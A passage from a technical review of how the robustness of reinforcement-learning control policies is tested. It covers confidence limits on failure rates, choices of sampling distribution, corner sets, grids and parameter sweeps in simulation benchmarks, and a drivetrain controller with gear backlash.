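The result reverses when the failure lies in the interior of the parameter space. If the policy fails only when two parameters are both in the middle fifth of their ranges, it fails in 4% of the space. Tests at all four corners pass, but 100 random draws have only a 1.7% chance of missing the failure.

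### Exact limits on a failure rate

When each run either passes or fails, the number of failures k in N independent runs follows a binomial distribution. The standard method for finding exact confidence limits on the true failure rate p comes from Clopper and Pearson (1934). The upper limit is the value of p at which the probability of k or fewer failures is just low enough to reject that value, and the lower limit is the value at which the probability of k or more failures is just low enough. With no failures, the upper limit is 1 − δ^(1/N), which is the sample-size rule solved for ε.

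Dreossi, Fremont and colleagues (2019), in *VERIFAI*, present a toolkit that searches simulations for failures. They trained a neural network to balance a pole on a moving cart, then varied the pole's mass and length and the cart's starting position and rotation. The controller violated its specification 38 times in 1,000 tests. The specification was a slightly modified version of the usual limits, which allow the cart to move at most 2.4 m and the pole to tilt at most 12 degrees.

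If the 1,000 samples are independent, 38 failures give an exact 95% confidence interval of 2.7% to 5.2% for the failure rate. A tester who needs only an upper limit can use a one-sided 95% bound, which is 4.95%. These data would therefore just meet a requirement that the failure rate be at most 5% with 95% confidence, but not with 99% confidence.

It is doubtful that the draws were independent. The figure's caption calls the parameters "randomly-sampled", but the text describes sampling "guided by the reward function". Guided sampling favors conditions where the policy is likely to fail, so failures are probably more frequent in the sample than in the box as a whole, and the binomial formula doesn't apply. The 38 failures do prove that failing conditions exist, which is what the tool was meant to show.

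### CORE-RL: nine settings, four policies

*CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) presents a procedure, based on exact limits, for buyers who receive a policy as a sealed program and can observe only its actions. An episode counts as failed if the policy doesn't complete its task or if its total safety cost exceeds a budget of 100. Counting both as failures prevents a policy from looking safe because it gives up early. A policy passes at a given setting if the upper limit on its failure rate is at most 5%, at 90% confidence.

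The Clopper–Pearson method is used because the usual normal approximation is unreliable for failure rates near 0 or 1. With no failures, the approximation gives an interval of zero width. Clopper–Pearson needs 45 failure-free episodes to show with 90% confidence that the failure rate is at most 5%. With one failure, it needs 77 episodes in total; with ten, 306; and with fifty, 1,202.

In one experiment, GS and colleagues tested four policies that had to drive a simulated car to a goal. They trained one policy with each of PPO, TRPO and the Lagrangian versions of both. PPO and TRPO are standard reinforcement learning algorithms, and the Lagrangian versions add a penalty for safety cost. The researchers multiplied the car's mass and friction by 0.75, 1.00 or 1.25, in all nine combinations, and ran 10,000 episodes at each. Four of the combinations are corners, where both multipliers are at an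 extreme.

If nine tests each gave a limit with 90% confidence and their errors were independent, at least one limit would be wrong 61% of the time. The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted error of 10% by nine, so each limit has 98.9% confidence and all nine hold together with at least 90% confidence.

| Policy | Failure rate over the nine settings | Corrected upper limit | Settings passed |
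| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PPO | 18.2–21.6% | 19.1–22.6% | 0 of 9 |
| TRPO | 17.4–21.9% | 18.3–22.9% | 0 of 9 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 10.8–18.1% | 11.6–19.0% | 0 of 9 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 4.6–5.3% | 5.1–5.8% | 0 of 9 |

All four policies fail at all nine settings. The first three have failure rates far above the 5% limit. TRPO-Lagrangian had an observed rate below 5% at eight settings, but it failed there because 10,000 episodes were too few to rule out a true rate above 5%. Without the correction, it would have passed at five settings. If its true rate is 4.7%, it would need more than 25,000 episodes per setting for a 50% chance of passing.

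The hardest setting depended on the policy. PPO and TRPO failed most often with high friction, and PPO-Lagrangian with low friction. TRPO-Lagrangian's only observed rate above 5% came at the corner where both mass and friction were low. Every policy had its highest observed rate at a corner, though for PPO the point with normal mass and high friction tied with it. Testing only the four corners would therefore have found these rates with less than half the testing. The rates were at three different corners, so testing only two would have missed the highest rate for at least one policy.

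When a policy's failure rate is close to the limit, chance can decide whether it passes. With 10,000 episodes and a failure rate near 5%, the standard error is about 0.2 percentage points. In three separate batches at nominal mass and friction, TRPO-Lagrangian failed in 4.60%, 4.81% and 4.59% of episodes, and did not meet the limit in any of them. When GS and colleagues added a little Gaussian noise to the car's actions, the rate was 4.44% and the policy passed. When they instead drew the physical parameters at random for every episode, the policy passed at a randomization level of 0.25 but not at 0.10 or 0.50. Noise is unlikely to have made the car safer, and a difference of one or two standard errors explains the pattern.

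Certifying an average return is much harder than certifying a failure rate. CORE-RL uses Hoeffding's inequality, which subtracts a margin proportional to the range of possible returns. At nominal settings, TRPO-Lagrangian had a mean return of 23 and a certified lower limit of −277, which is valid but too low to be useful. That margin of 300 after 10,000 episodes implies an assumed range of 20,000. A pass-or-fail score has a range of 1, so its margin is much smaller.

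The correction covers only the nine settings. Each setting has its own limit on the failure rate, averaged over random starts. To cover the rest of the box, a tester also has to draw mass and friction at random, which requires choosing a distribution for them.

### Where the sampling distribution comes from

The sample-size rule holds for any distribution ρ, but its result applies only to that ρ. Bai and colleagues illustrate this with two extreme choices of ρ for the same controller and the same box. If ρ never produces a failing condition, the failure probability is 0, and if it never produces a passing condition, the failure probability is 1.

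Ordinary choices of probability distribution also affect the average result. Lagoa and Barmish (2002), in *Distributionally Robust Monte Carlo Simulation*, consider a mass on a spring with a stiffness k between 0.2 and 0.8. A slowly varying force moves the mass by about 1/k per unit of force. The average movement per unit of force is 2.31 if k is uniform over its range and 2.00 if k is tightly clustered around 0.5, as it might be for springs from a precise factory.

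One way to avoid the problem is to use uniform draws only to measure volume. *Fast Universal Algorithms for Robustness Analysis* (2008) treats the uncertainty as fixed but unknown, and estimates the proportion of the uncertainty set that meets the requirement. This proportion does not describe how often each condition occurs, but it does depend on the scale used for each parameter. In the Walker's friction range of 0.1 to 4.0, values below 0.4 take up 8% of the range on an ordinary scale and 38% on a logarithmic one.

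Barmish and Lagoa (1997), in *The uniform distribution*, offer a stronger defense of uniform sampling. They assume that the parameters vary independently around their nominal values, that deviations up and down are equally likely, and that large deviations are no more likely than small ones. The tester doesn't need to know which of the many distributions that fit these assumptions is correct. Under a further condition on the passing region, the uniform distribution gives the lowest probability of passing, so a pass rate from uniform draws is a conservative estimate for the whole class.

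Suppose a single parameter can deviate from its nominal value by up to r in either direction, and the controller passes for deviations up to t. Under uniform sampling, it passes with probability t/r. Any other distribution in the class gives deviations up to t at least as much probability, so the controller passes at least as often. The same result holds for several parameters if the passing region is convex (without dents or holes) and symmetric around the nominal point.

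A second sufficient condition, which Lagoa and Barmish describe in their 2002 survey, suits control policies better. It requires that whenever a point passes, every point in the smaller box between it and the nominal point also passes. If the nominal values are at the center, the corner failure in the table above meets this condition, and its probability is at most 0.1^d for every distribution in the class.

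The two researchers argue that failing regions are often shaped like icicles, thin spikes that extend inward from the edge of the box and hold little volume. In one example with 12 uncertain coefficients, Kharitonov's theorem guarantees stability up to deviations of 0.021. The researchers raised the limit to 0.03 and drew 100,000 points. For each point, they used Kharitonov's four polynomials to test the stability of the whole box between that point and the nominal one. The test succeeded for 99.936% of the draws, which puts the estimated risk of instability below 0.1% for every distribution in the class.

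Bai and colleagues object that passing regions are generally not convex and symmetric when the parameters enter nonlinearly. The 2002 survey shows the consequence for a circuit with two uncertain capacitors, whose output voltage had to stay within 96.3 volts. Uniform draws passed with a probability of 0.691, but another distribution in the class, uniform over a smaller central box, passed with a probability of only 0.486. Lagoa and Barmish prove that the lowest pass rate always comes from uniform draws over some centered box, possibly shrunk by a different amount in each direction. A tester can therefore repeat the sampling in smaller boxes and keep the lowest rate, although with many parameters there are too many combinations of widths to try.

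The assumption of symmetry fits poorly with benchmarks such as the Walker, whose nominal friction is only 15% of the way up its range. The assumption of independence can matter even more. Parameters might vary together, for example if cold weather both stiffens a robot's joints and weakens its battery. If all d parameters in the corner example rise and fall together, each still uniform over its own range, they are all in the failing tenth in the same draws. The failure probability is then 10% for any d. With three parameters, that is a hundred times the probability for independent draws.

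Bai and colleagues also argue for uniform sampling. Any other distribution covers some part of the box more thinly, and the worst condition could be there. If only J's maximum rate of change is known, uniform sampling therefore needs the fewest draws to come close to the true worst case, though the number of draws still grows exponentially with the number of parameters.

In *Probability in Control?*, the control theorist Willems rejects the approach more broadly. He writes that engineers seldom explain where their probabilities come from, and that "randomization has little to offer" because robust stability means stability for all values of the uncertain parameters. He also struggles to imagine a designer who knows how often each version of a machine occurs but can't measure the machine at hand. Mass production is a plausible case, because a manufacturer can weigh a few hundred robots and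 ship one policy for all of them. But the manufacturer has no comparable data on the friction of its customers' floors, so a uniform distribution over friction describes only the range the tester chose.

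## Simulation benchmarks: grids, single-parameter sweeps and sets of extremes

Researchers who compare training methods for simulated robots run every policy on a chosen set of conditions and compare the returns. They rarely compute a certificate or a confidence limit. The sets range from a few values of one parameter to grids of 1,000 conditions, and the ranking of the methods can change with the set.

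### Curves along one parameter

*Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Pinto, Davidson and colleagues, 2017) tested a method called RARL, which trains two policies alternately. One controls the robot, and the other is an adversary that pushes the robot at fixed points, such as its feet, to lower its return. Mass and friction keep their nominal values throughout training. The idea is that errors in mass or friction act on a robot much like extra forces, so a policy that withstands pushes should also cope with a heavier body or a different floor.

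"Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning" compares its method, RARL, with plain TRPO, using 50 policies per task trained from different random seeds. The first sweep varies a single mass and leaves everything else at its nominal value. That mass is the pole's in a pole-balancing task, and the torso's for the Walker, the HalfCheetah (a flat, two-legged runner) and the Hopper (a one-legged hopping figure). The second sweep varies only friction, for the Walker, HalfCheetah and Hopper. The paper reports that RARL did clearly better in both sweeps, and that the baseline's return fell sharply once friction moved away from its training value.

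Pinto and colleagues also varied mass and friction together for the Hopper and the HalfCheetah and showed the results as a color map. RARL had the higher return at most combinations. They present RARL as a way to raise the tail average, but they report mean returns at each condition, so readers have to find the worst condition on the plots themselves.

Two sweeps of ten values each take 20 conditions in the Walker's box, while a full grid takes 100. With d parameters and m values for each, sweeps take d·m conditions and a grid takes m^d. But each sweep varies one parameter and holds the other at its nominal value, so the sweeps don't reach any corner of the box. The friction sweep includes slick ground under a 3.53 kg torso, and the mass sweep includes a 5 kg torso at a friction of 0.7, but neither includes a 5 kg torso on slick ground.

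The cross is enough if the effects of the two parameters simply add up. Write f₀ and m₀ for the nominal friction and mass. The effects are additive if, for every f and m,

J(f, m) = J(f, m₀) + J(f₀, m) − J(f₀, m₀).

Suppose a Walker policy has a return of 4,500 at the nominal point, 3,500 on the slickest ground and 3,000 with the heaviest torso. If the losses are additive, the return with both changes is 2,000. If the combination instead makes the robot fall at its third step, the return may be close to zero, which a reader could not predict from either sweep. A joint map like the one for the Hopper lets a reader check whether the losses are additive.

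### Sweeping one parameter while the others vary at random

A tester can also sweep one parameter and draw the others at random for every episode. Each point on the curve then estimates

g(θ₁) = E[ J(θ₁, θ₂, …, θ_d) ],

where the expectation is over the other parameters. This curve draws on the whole box and not just on a cross, but averaging can hide the interactions. For J = θ₁·θ₂, with both parameters uniform between −1 and 1, g is zero everywhere. The plot would suggest that θ₁ has no effect, although at θ₂ = 1 it moves the return from −1 to 1.

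Failures at rare combinations of parameters are also hard to see in a sweep. The policy from the section on random samples scores 0 when all d parameters are in the outer tenth of their ranges, each at one particular end, and 1,000 otherwise. If the other parameters are fixed at values outside those tenths, the sweep's curve is flat at 1,000. If they are drawn at random, the average score in the last tenth of the sweep drops to 900 for two parameters, 990 for three and 999 for four. The drop is easy to see for two parameters, but for four it would be too small to distinguish from noise.

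Plotting the mean of the worst tenth of results at each value also helps. In the last tenth of the sweep, that curve falls to 0 with two parameters and to 900 with three. With four it is 990, so a tester would need a different method, such as testing the corners.

### Default, random and extreme conditions

Packer, Gao and colleagues built a benchmark with a separate set of extremes in *Assessing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018). Its six tasks are four small classics, including balancing a pole and driving a car up a hill, and versions of HalfCheetah and Hopper. Each task has two or three adjustable parameters. The default version keeps them constant, the random version draws them from a box around the defaults, and the extreme version draws them from outside that box.

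The ranges for the pendulum task, in the simulator's units, show how this works:

| Version | Length | Mass |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Default | 1 | 1 |
| Random | 0.75 to 1.25 | 0.75 to 1.25 |
| Extreme | 0.5 to 0.75, or 1.25 to 1.5 | 0.5 to 0.75, or 1.25 to 1.5 |

In the extreme version, the simulator draws length and mass independently at the start of each episode. The conditions therefore fall in four small boxes, each touching a corner of the random box from the outside. With d parameters there are 2^d such boxes. Sampling at random from these boxes differs from using a corner set, which would repeat exactly four conditions.

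The two versions together leave a large gap. If length and mass both run from 0.5 to 1.5, the random version covers the central quarter of that square and the extreme version covers another quarter. Neither covers the remaining half, where one parameter is extreme and the other ordinary, so a policy that failed only with a long pendulum of ordinary mass would pass both tests. The acrobot, a two-link pendulum that has to swing itself up, has three parameters with these same ranges, and the gap grows to three quarters of the volume.

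Drawing from extreme ranges doesn't guarantee hard conditions either. In the hill-climbing task, PPO succeeded in 84.1% of episodes when Packer and colleagues trained and tested it on random conditions. Its score for extrapolation, which includes the extremes, was 90.2%. They suspected that easy settings, such as a light car with a strong engine, dominate the extreme version. A map of returns for a policy from another algorithm supported this, showing higher returns in the extreme ranges than in the random range.

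The published ranges explain much of it. The extreme version draws the car's driving force uniformly from two intervals, 0.0001 to 0.0005 and 0.005 to 0.01. The upper interval is more than twelve times as long, so it receives 93% of the draws. The mass falls in its own upper interval 91% of the time. A weak engine in a heavy car, presumably the hardest combination, therefore comes up in 7% of draws. A corner set would weight all four combinations equally, and scoring each policy by its lowest result across the combinations would make the weights irrelevant.

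### How the rankings changed

Packer and colleagues summarize each training method with three success rates. "Default" means training and testing at the default values, and "interpolation" means training and testing on random conditions. "Extrapolation" is the geometric mean of three rates: default training with random tests, default training with extreme tests, and random training with extreme tests. Each test has 1,000 episodes. The table covers policy networks without memory and gives averages over the six tasks, with standard deviations over five repetitions.

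| Training method | Default | Interpolation | Extrapolation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A2C | 78.1% ± 6.1 | 76.6% ± 1.5 | 63.7% ± 2.1 |
| PPO | 78.2% ± 1.5 | 70.6% ± 6.7 | 48.4% ± 3.2 |
| EPOpt with PPO | 85.4% ± 8.1 | 85.2% ± 6.6 | 59.3% ± 5.8 |

A2C and PPO are standard algorithms with no special provision for changing physics. EPOpt targets the tail average. After a warm-up, it runs 100 episodes under varying conditions and learns only from the ten with the lowest returns. EPOpt came first on default and interpolation, but A2C came first on extrapolation. A2C and PPO tied at the default values, but A2C was 15 points ahead on extrapolation, so a test at the default values alone would not have shown the difference.

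A2C's 4.5-point lead over EPOpt is less secure, because the two spreads overlap and the lead comes almost entirely from two of the small tasks. A2C led by 36 points on the pendulum and by 20 on pole balancing, while EPOpt led by 13 on the HalfCheetah and by 20 on the Hopper. EPOpt's pendulum results varied about as much as they would if one of its five repetitions had failed completely and the other four had done about equally well. For a legged robot, this evidence favors EPOpt despite its lower average.

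The change in ranking also can't be attributed to the test conditions alone, because the three columns cover policies that were trained differently, and one of the three rates in the extrapolation score involves no extreme conditions. The ranges also favor some methods over others. The researchers chose them by hand so that a PPO policy trained at the default values would struggle at the corners of the random box and fail at the outermost corners of the extreme boxes, which partly explains PPO's low extrapolation score.

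### A grid over the whole box

Tanabe and colleagues, who developed M2TD3, tested every policy on a grid with ten evenly spaced values for each uncertain parameter. Their 19 tasks have one to three such parameters, which gives 10, 100 or 1,000 conditions. At 30 episodes per condition, testing one policy on a three-parameter task takes 30,000 episodes. They trained ten policies per method and task, calculated each policy's lowest and mean return over the grid, and averaged each measure over the ten policies.

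The boxes for the legged robots in the three-parameter tasks are:

| Robot | Parameter ranges | Nominal values |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ant | torso mass 0.1–3.0, front left leg mass 0.01–3.0, front right leg mass 0.01–3.0 | 0.33, 0.04, 0.06 |
| HalfCheetah | friction 0.1–4.0, torso mass 0.1–7.0, back thigh mass 0.1–3.0 | 0.4, 6.36, 1.53 |
| Hopper | friction 0.1–3.0, torso mass 0.1–3.0, thigh mass 0.1–4.0 | 1.00, 3.53, 3.93 |
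| Walker | friction 0.1–4.0, torso mass 0.1–5.0, thigh mass 0.1–6.0 | 0.7, 3.53, 3.93 |

These boxes are very large. At one corner of its box, the Ant, a four-legged robot, has a left front leg 75 times as heavy as normal and a torso at its lower mass limit, so that leg alone weighs 30 times as much as the torso. No factory would produce such a robot, so a poor worst-case score in this box is weak evidence of how a policy handles ordinary variation.

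The next table compares M2TD3 with domain randomization on some of the tasks. Both use the learning algorithm TD3 as their base.

| Task | Worst, M2TD3 | Worst, domain randomization | Mean, M2TD3 | Mean, domain randomization |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ant, 3 parameters | 100 | −320 | 2,660 | 3,620 |
| HalfCheetah, 3 parameters | 930 | 1,090 | 3,790 | 5,540 |
| Hopper, 2 parameters | 533 | 468 | 2,510 | 1,890 |
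| Hopper, 3 parameters | 284 | 210 | 850 | 1,500 |
| Walker, 2 parameters | 3,140 | 2,310 | 4,720 | 4,540 |
| Walker, 3 parameters | 1,940 | 1,320 | 4,270 | 4,480 |
| Pole on a cart, 2 parameters | 356 | 57 | 613 | 918 |

The highest possible return in the pole task is 1,000. Policies trained with domain randomization therefore balance the pole for most of the episode under most conditions, but drop it almost at once under the worst one. Policies trained with M2TD3 have a mean return one third lower and a worst-case return six times as high.

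M2TD3 has the higher worst score in 13 of the 19 tasks, and domain randomization has the higher mean in 13. The two scores favor different methods in seven tasks, where M2TD3 has the higher worst score and domain randomization the higher mean. Each method leads on both scores in six of the other 12. Some of the gaps are within the noise. On the two-parameter Walker, for example, the worst scores differ by 830 but have standard errors of 390 and 500.

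The training records also suggest that testing only the ends of a range may not be enough. Tanabe and colleagues tested M2TD3's policies repeatedly during training on the HalfCheetah task, with friction as the only parameter. Of the ten friction values tested, the one where the policy did worst alternated between 0.1, about 0.5 and 4.0. The middle value is the closest on the grid to the nominal friction of 0.4, so at times a policy did worst near the simulator's default, which a test of only the two extremes would have missed. These policies were unfinished, but the result fits the suspicion of Zouitine and colleagues, in their work on static RL problems, that the return can have several local minima as the physics changes.

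### The same policies in different boxes

Tanabe and colleagues also trained policies with plain TD3 at the nominal values and tested them in every box for the same robot. Because the policies stay the same, any change in score comes from the test conditions.

| Robot and box | Worst | Mean |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hopper, friction 0.1–2.0 | 2,840 | 2,970 |
| Hopper, friction 0.1–3.0 | 400 | 2,390 |
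| Hopper, friction and torso mass | 210 | 1,540 |
| Hopper, friction, torso and thigh mass | 140 | 1,150 |
| Walker, friction 0.1–4.0 | 680 | 3,120 |
| Walker, friction and torso mass | 280 | 2,700 |
| Walker, friction, torso and thigh mass | 170 | 2,600 |

Raising the upper friction limit from 2.0 to 3.0 cut the Hopper's worst score from 2,840 to 400, so the policies almost certainly break down somewhere between those two limits. They look robust in the smaller box, where the worst score is within 5% of the mean, but fragile in the larger one. The mean fell by only a fifth because most of the grid still lies in the friction range they can handle.

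Adding parameters had a similar effect on the Walker. The worst score was 680 in a sweep of friction alone and fell by three quarters when the two masses varied as well, while the mean fell by 17%. Part of the drop in the worst score may be noise, since the lowest of 1,000 noisy averages tends to fall further below its true value than the lowest of ten.

The Hopper's boxes have another peculiarity. In the tasks with two and three parameters, torso mass runs from 0.1 to 3.0, but the nominal mass is 3.53. The default robot is outside the box, and every robot in the test has a torso at least 15% lighter than the default. This changes the meaning of the scores in several ways:

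- In the other tasks, the worst score can't exceed the best possible return at the nominal values, because those values belong to the box. The Hopper has no such ceiling.
- A policy trained at the nominal values never meets its own torso mass in the test. This may be one reason why its mean fell from 2,390 to 1,540 when torso mass joined the test, a far steeper drop than the Walker's.
- The test includes no torso heavier than normal, so it can't show whether the Hopper could carry a load.

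Tanabe and colleagues state the exception in their appendix. It is easy to overlook, however, and later users of the boxes inherit it.

The size of the box can also change which training method looks better. When the Hopper's friction ran up to 3.0, M2TD3 had a worst score of 621 and domain randomization 528. When the researchers trained and tested new policies with friction up to 2.0, M2TD3's worst score was 2,880 and domain randomization's was 3,420. They argue that when the return varies little over the box, a method that raises the average also raises the worst case, and its training is more stable. The ranking in the larger box is uncertain because domain randomization's score there has a standard error of 255.

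### RRLS: one grid for several training methods

The RRLS suite turned these boxes into a shared benchmark. A function takes a parameter box and returns a uniform grid of test conditions, with an adjustable number of values per parameter. Zouitine and colleagues supply a default grid for every box so that research groups can test under the same conditions. They reused the Hopper's boxes, which still exclude the nominal torso mass.

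Tasks with the same name can have different parameter ranges. For the one-parameter HalfCheetah task, the RRLS paper lists friction from 0.1 to 3.0, while the M2TD3 paper uses 0.1 to 4.0. The difference matters a good deal, because in the M2TD3 paper, domain randomization's worst score was 6,760 for the range up to 3.0 and 3,190 for the range up to 4.0, with the policy retrained for each range.

Zouitine and colleagues compared five methods on the three-parameter boxes of five robots, with ten policies per method and five episodes per policy at each grid point. The methods were TD3, M2TD3, domain randomization, RARL and NR-MDP, in which an adversary interferes with the robot's motor commands. To combine results from robots with very different returns, they rescaled the scores so that TD3 trained at nominal values gets 0 and M2TD3 gets 1. A score of 1.68 means an improvement over TD3 that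 is 1.68 times M2TD3's.

| Training method | Worst case | Average |
| --- | --- | --- |
| TD3 at nominal values | 0 | 0 |
| NR-MDP | −0.58 | −0.58 |
| RARL | 0.33 | −0.30 |
| Domain randomization | 0.52 | 1.68 |
| M2TD3 | 1 | 1 |

Domain randomization has the highest average performance on all five robots. M2TD3 has the highest worst-case performance on four of them, and domain randomization is slightly ahead on the HalfCheetah. The M2TD3 paper reports the same four-to-one split in worst-case performance for these robots, so two groups' experiments agree on this point.

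RARL beats TD3 on the worst case for every robot but falls below it on average for three of the five. Zouitine and colleagues take this as an example of a robust method whose policies may be of little practical use. In the 2017 curves, by contrast, RARL beat its baseline over most masses and frictions. However, the two studies differ in their algorithms as well as their test conditions, since the RRLS version of RARL is built on TD3 instead of TRPO and is also compared with TD3.

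In the M2TD3 paper, a TRPO version of RARL had a mean return of 379 over the Walker's friction range, compared with 3,120 for TD3 trained at the nominal friction. According to Tanabe and colleagues, the likely causes are that RARL's alternating updates may fail to converge and that TRPO often needs more training than their experiments allowed. A low score for RARL in a later benchmark is therefore weak evidence against the original results.

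Rescaling also magnifies noise when the gap between M2TD3 and TD3 is small, because it divides by that gap. On the task where a humanoid has to stand up from the floor, M2TD3's worst-case score is 1.0 with a spread of 3.32, and domain randomization's is 0.04 with a spread of 4.1. The spreads are too large to rank the two methods by these scores, but the task still counts for a fifth of the averages in the table.

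### The minimum at each distance from nominal

In *Lipschitz-Regularized Critics Lead to Policy Robustness Against Transition Dynamics Uncertainty*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) use a score that shows how far from the nominal values a policy starts to fail, which a single minimum over a grid doesn't show. They lay out a square grid over two parameters, with the nominal condition in the center cell. A cell's distance ρ from the center is the larger of its horizontal and vertical distances, counted in cells. The score at ρ, called ρ-robustness, is the lowest mean return among all cells at exactly that distance.

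Cells at the same distance from the nominal cell form a square ring. Ring 0 is the nominal cell itself, ring 1 is its eight neighbors, and ring ρ has 8ρ cells for ρ ≥ 1. On an 11 by 11 grid, the outermost ring has 40 cells. Four are corners, and in the other 36 only one parameter is at its limit.

Chen and colleagues tested PPO-PGDLC, a training method that changes how PPO estimates future reward. It replaces the value of each state the robot reaches with the lowest value found among similar states, and it penalizes estimates that change abruptly. Training uses only nominal physics. In a pole-balancing task, they multiplied mass and friction by 11 factors from 0.2 to 1.8. On rings 0 to 2, where mass and friction changed by no more than a third, PPO and one version of PPO-PGDLC both scored about 498. On ring 4, PPO scored 252 and PPO-PGDLC scored 390. A test limited to rings 0 to 2 would have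 found no difference between them.

They then trained policies for the Go2, a four-legged robot, and tested them in simulation on a 7 by 7 grid. They multiplied friction by seven factors from 0.4 to 2.5 and changed the torso's mass by −4.5 to 4.5 kg, with 25 episodes per cell. The table gives the ring scores for bounding, a gait in which the two front legs move together, as do the two back legs. The number λ sets the strength of the penalty on abrupt changes.

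| Ring | Cells | PPO | PPO-PGDLC, λ = 0.001 | PPO-PGDLC, λ = 0.01 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 11.3 | 14.2 | 13.5 |
| 1 | 8 | 11.2 | 13.6 | 12.4 |
| 2 | 16 | 10.5 | 11.6 | 10.8 |
| 3 | 24 | 9.0 | 3.1 | 9.1 |

With λ = 0.001, the policy is the best of the three on rings 0 to 2 and by far the worst on ring 3. Reporting only the minimum over the whole grid, 3.1, would hide its advantage near the nominal values, and testing only rings 0 to 2 would make it look clearly best. It might be a reasonable choice, but only for someone who knows the robot's load to within 3 kg and its floor about as well.

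Chen and colleagues name λ = 0.001 as the best setting for bounding, but this is true only up to ring 2. They also report that PPO-PGDLC beats PPO on seven of eight rings (four for bounding and four for trotting). That count uses the best of four λ values on each ring, and no single value beats PPO on more than six. Since a robot has to run with one setting, six is the more relevant number for a user.

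The ring score doesn't show which cell was the worst, so the 3.1 could come from a corner or from an edge cell where friction is normal and only the mass is extreme. A sweep of mass alone would find a failure in that edge cell but not one at a corner. The distance depends on the grid's spacing. On the Go2 grid, one step is 1.5 kg of mass, but for friction it is a factor of 0.8 going down and 1.5 going up.

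Scores can rise from one ring to the next, as they did from 473 to 476 for one pole-balancing policy. Finding the worst case within a given distance therefore means taking the lowest score over all rings up to that distance.

On the real Go2, the researchers tested loads of 2 kg and 4 kg, each at three walking speeds, and varied no other physical parameter. PPO-PGDLC moved more smoothly in all six tests but kept closer to the commanded speed in only three. These loads correspond to the positive half of a mass sweep, so the experiment doesn't check the simulated results for a light robot or unusual friction.

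### Conditions that help to choose the policy

The benchmarks so far use the grid mainly to evaluate finished policies. *Evolutionary Bilevel Reward Shaping for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Usaratniwart, Gao and colleagues, 2026) also uses some of the conditions during development. It divides the conditions into three groups. The policy learns from complete episodes under a few training conditions. For a larger number of validation conditions, the developer sees only the total reward of each episode. The final evaluation uses unseen test conditions.

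This division suits cases where someone else controls the validation conditions. Their example is a program that searches computer networks for weaknesses. Its developer can record everything in a private test network, but a client may agree to report only a score from a copy of its own systems.

The GERS method uses the validation scores to adjust the reward function. It starts from a policy trained with the original reward. In each round, an optimizer proposes several modified reward functions, and PPO trains a separate copy of the current policy with each one, using only the training conditions. GERS then runs each resulting policy under the validation conditions and calculates its average return using the original reward. The policy with the highest average becomes the starting point for the next round, and the optimizer uses all the averages to propose better reward functions.

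On simulated robots, GERS did better under unseen conditions than PPO trained only on the training conditions. It performed about as well as domain randomization trained on both the training and validation conditions. Usaratniwart and colleagues conclude that a single number per validation condition can provide enough information to improve a policy's performance under other conditions.

GERS maximizes a mean, and its success under test conditions is also measured by a mean. As with domain randomization, small gains under most conditions can outweigh a complete failure under one, so GERS may keep a policy that fails under that condition. Choosing policies by their minimum return, or by their average return over the worst conditions, would give such a failure more weight. This would require no extra episodes, because the developer already has a return for each condition.

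Repeated selection can also bias the validation score. For a policy chosen in advance, the mean score over randomly drawn validation conditions is an unbiased estimate of the mean over the distribution they came from. After many rounds of keeping the highest scorer, the selected policy's validation mean tends to be too high, because some policies win by luck or because they happen to suit those particular conditions. The unseen test conditions correct for this only if nobody uses them to choose a policy.

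## One controller tested on random samples and on all 256 corners

Yonezawa and colleagues tested the same three controllers for a car's drivetrain on both a random sample and a complete corner set. None of the benchmarks above ran the same policies on both. A conventional controller had the lowest mean error of the three on 100 random drivetrains but the highest at the 256 corners.

### A drivetrain with a gap in it

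Gear teeth need a little play between them, which engineers call backlash. When a driver suddenly presses or releases the accelerator, the torque changes direction, and the teeth move freely across the gap and collide. The collision produces a shock torque that increases the vibration (Yonezawa, Kajiwara and colleagues, 2019, *Vibration Control of Automotive Drive System With Nonlinear Gear Backlash*).

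The simulated drivetrain has three masses in a row: an actuator of 1.04 kg, a small intermediate part of 0.039 kg and a vehicle body of 0.232 kg. Springs and dampers connect them, and the gap lies between the actuator and the intermediate part. Yonezawa, Yonezawa and Kajiwara (2025), in *Grey wolf optimization tuned drivetrain vibration controller with backlash compensation strategy*, give the rule for the spring at the gap. If the actuator is a distance x ahead of the intermediate part, the spring's stiffness is K and the gap parameter is δ, then the force is

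- K(x − δ) when x is above δ
- K(x + δ) when x is below −δ
- zero in between.

While the force is zero, the motor moves only the actuator and has no influence on the body.

Each run lasts four seconds, and the controller adjusts the motor's push every 6 milliseconds. The body has to follow a target that stays near one level for the first two seconds and near another for the last two. The score is the 2-norm of the tracking error, √(Σ e_k²), where e_k is the difference between the target and the body's position at step k, so a lower score means closer tracking.

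### Model-based, learned and combined

The model-based controller is a fixed linear rule called an H₂ controller. Engineers calculate it from the equations of the nominal drivetrain, which leave out the gap, by minimizing a weighted measure of vibration and motor effort.

The learned controller, a neural network with two hidden layers of 64 neurons, produces the entire motor command. Yonezawa and colleagues trained it for 500 episodes with the TD3 algorithm and domain randomization.

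The combined controller adds the output of a similar network to the model-based command. The network receives that command as an input, and its output has a fixed limit. *Model-based controller assisted domain randomization for transient vibration suppression* (Yonezawa, Yonezawa and Kajiwara, 2025), an earlier simulation study, shows how the two parts work together. Just after the target changes, the model-based part pushes too hard because its equations leave out the gap. The network pushes the other way, which slows the actuator before it reaches the far side of the gap and softens the collision.

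The 2026 study also includes a stability proof for the combined controller. The network's output is limited, so it can enlarge the region in which the system finally settles only by an amount the designer can calculate in advance. However, the proof assumes a fixed bound on the mismatch between the real drivetrain and the nominal model. When a mass differs from its nominal value, the mismatch grows with the motion, so it has a fixed bound only if the motion is already bounded. The proof therefore doesn't rule out instability far from the nominal values, so the tests are still needed.

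### The same box, tested in two ways

The box has eight dimensions, and its six physical parameters vary by 50% in either direction:

| Quantity | Nominal | Lower limit | Upper limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Body mass (kg) | 0.232 | 0.116 | 0.348 |
| Actuator mass (kg) | 1.04 | 0.52 | 1.56 |
| Damping, actuator to intermediate part (N·s/m) | 36 | 18 | 54 |
| Damping, intermediate part to body (N·s/m) | 12.5 | 6.25 | 18.75 |
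| Damping on the body (N·s/m) | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Gap δ (mm) | 5 | 2.5 | 7.5 |
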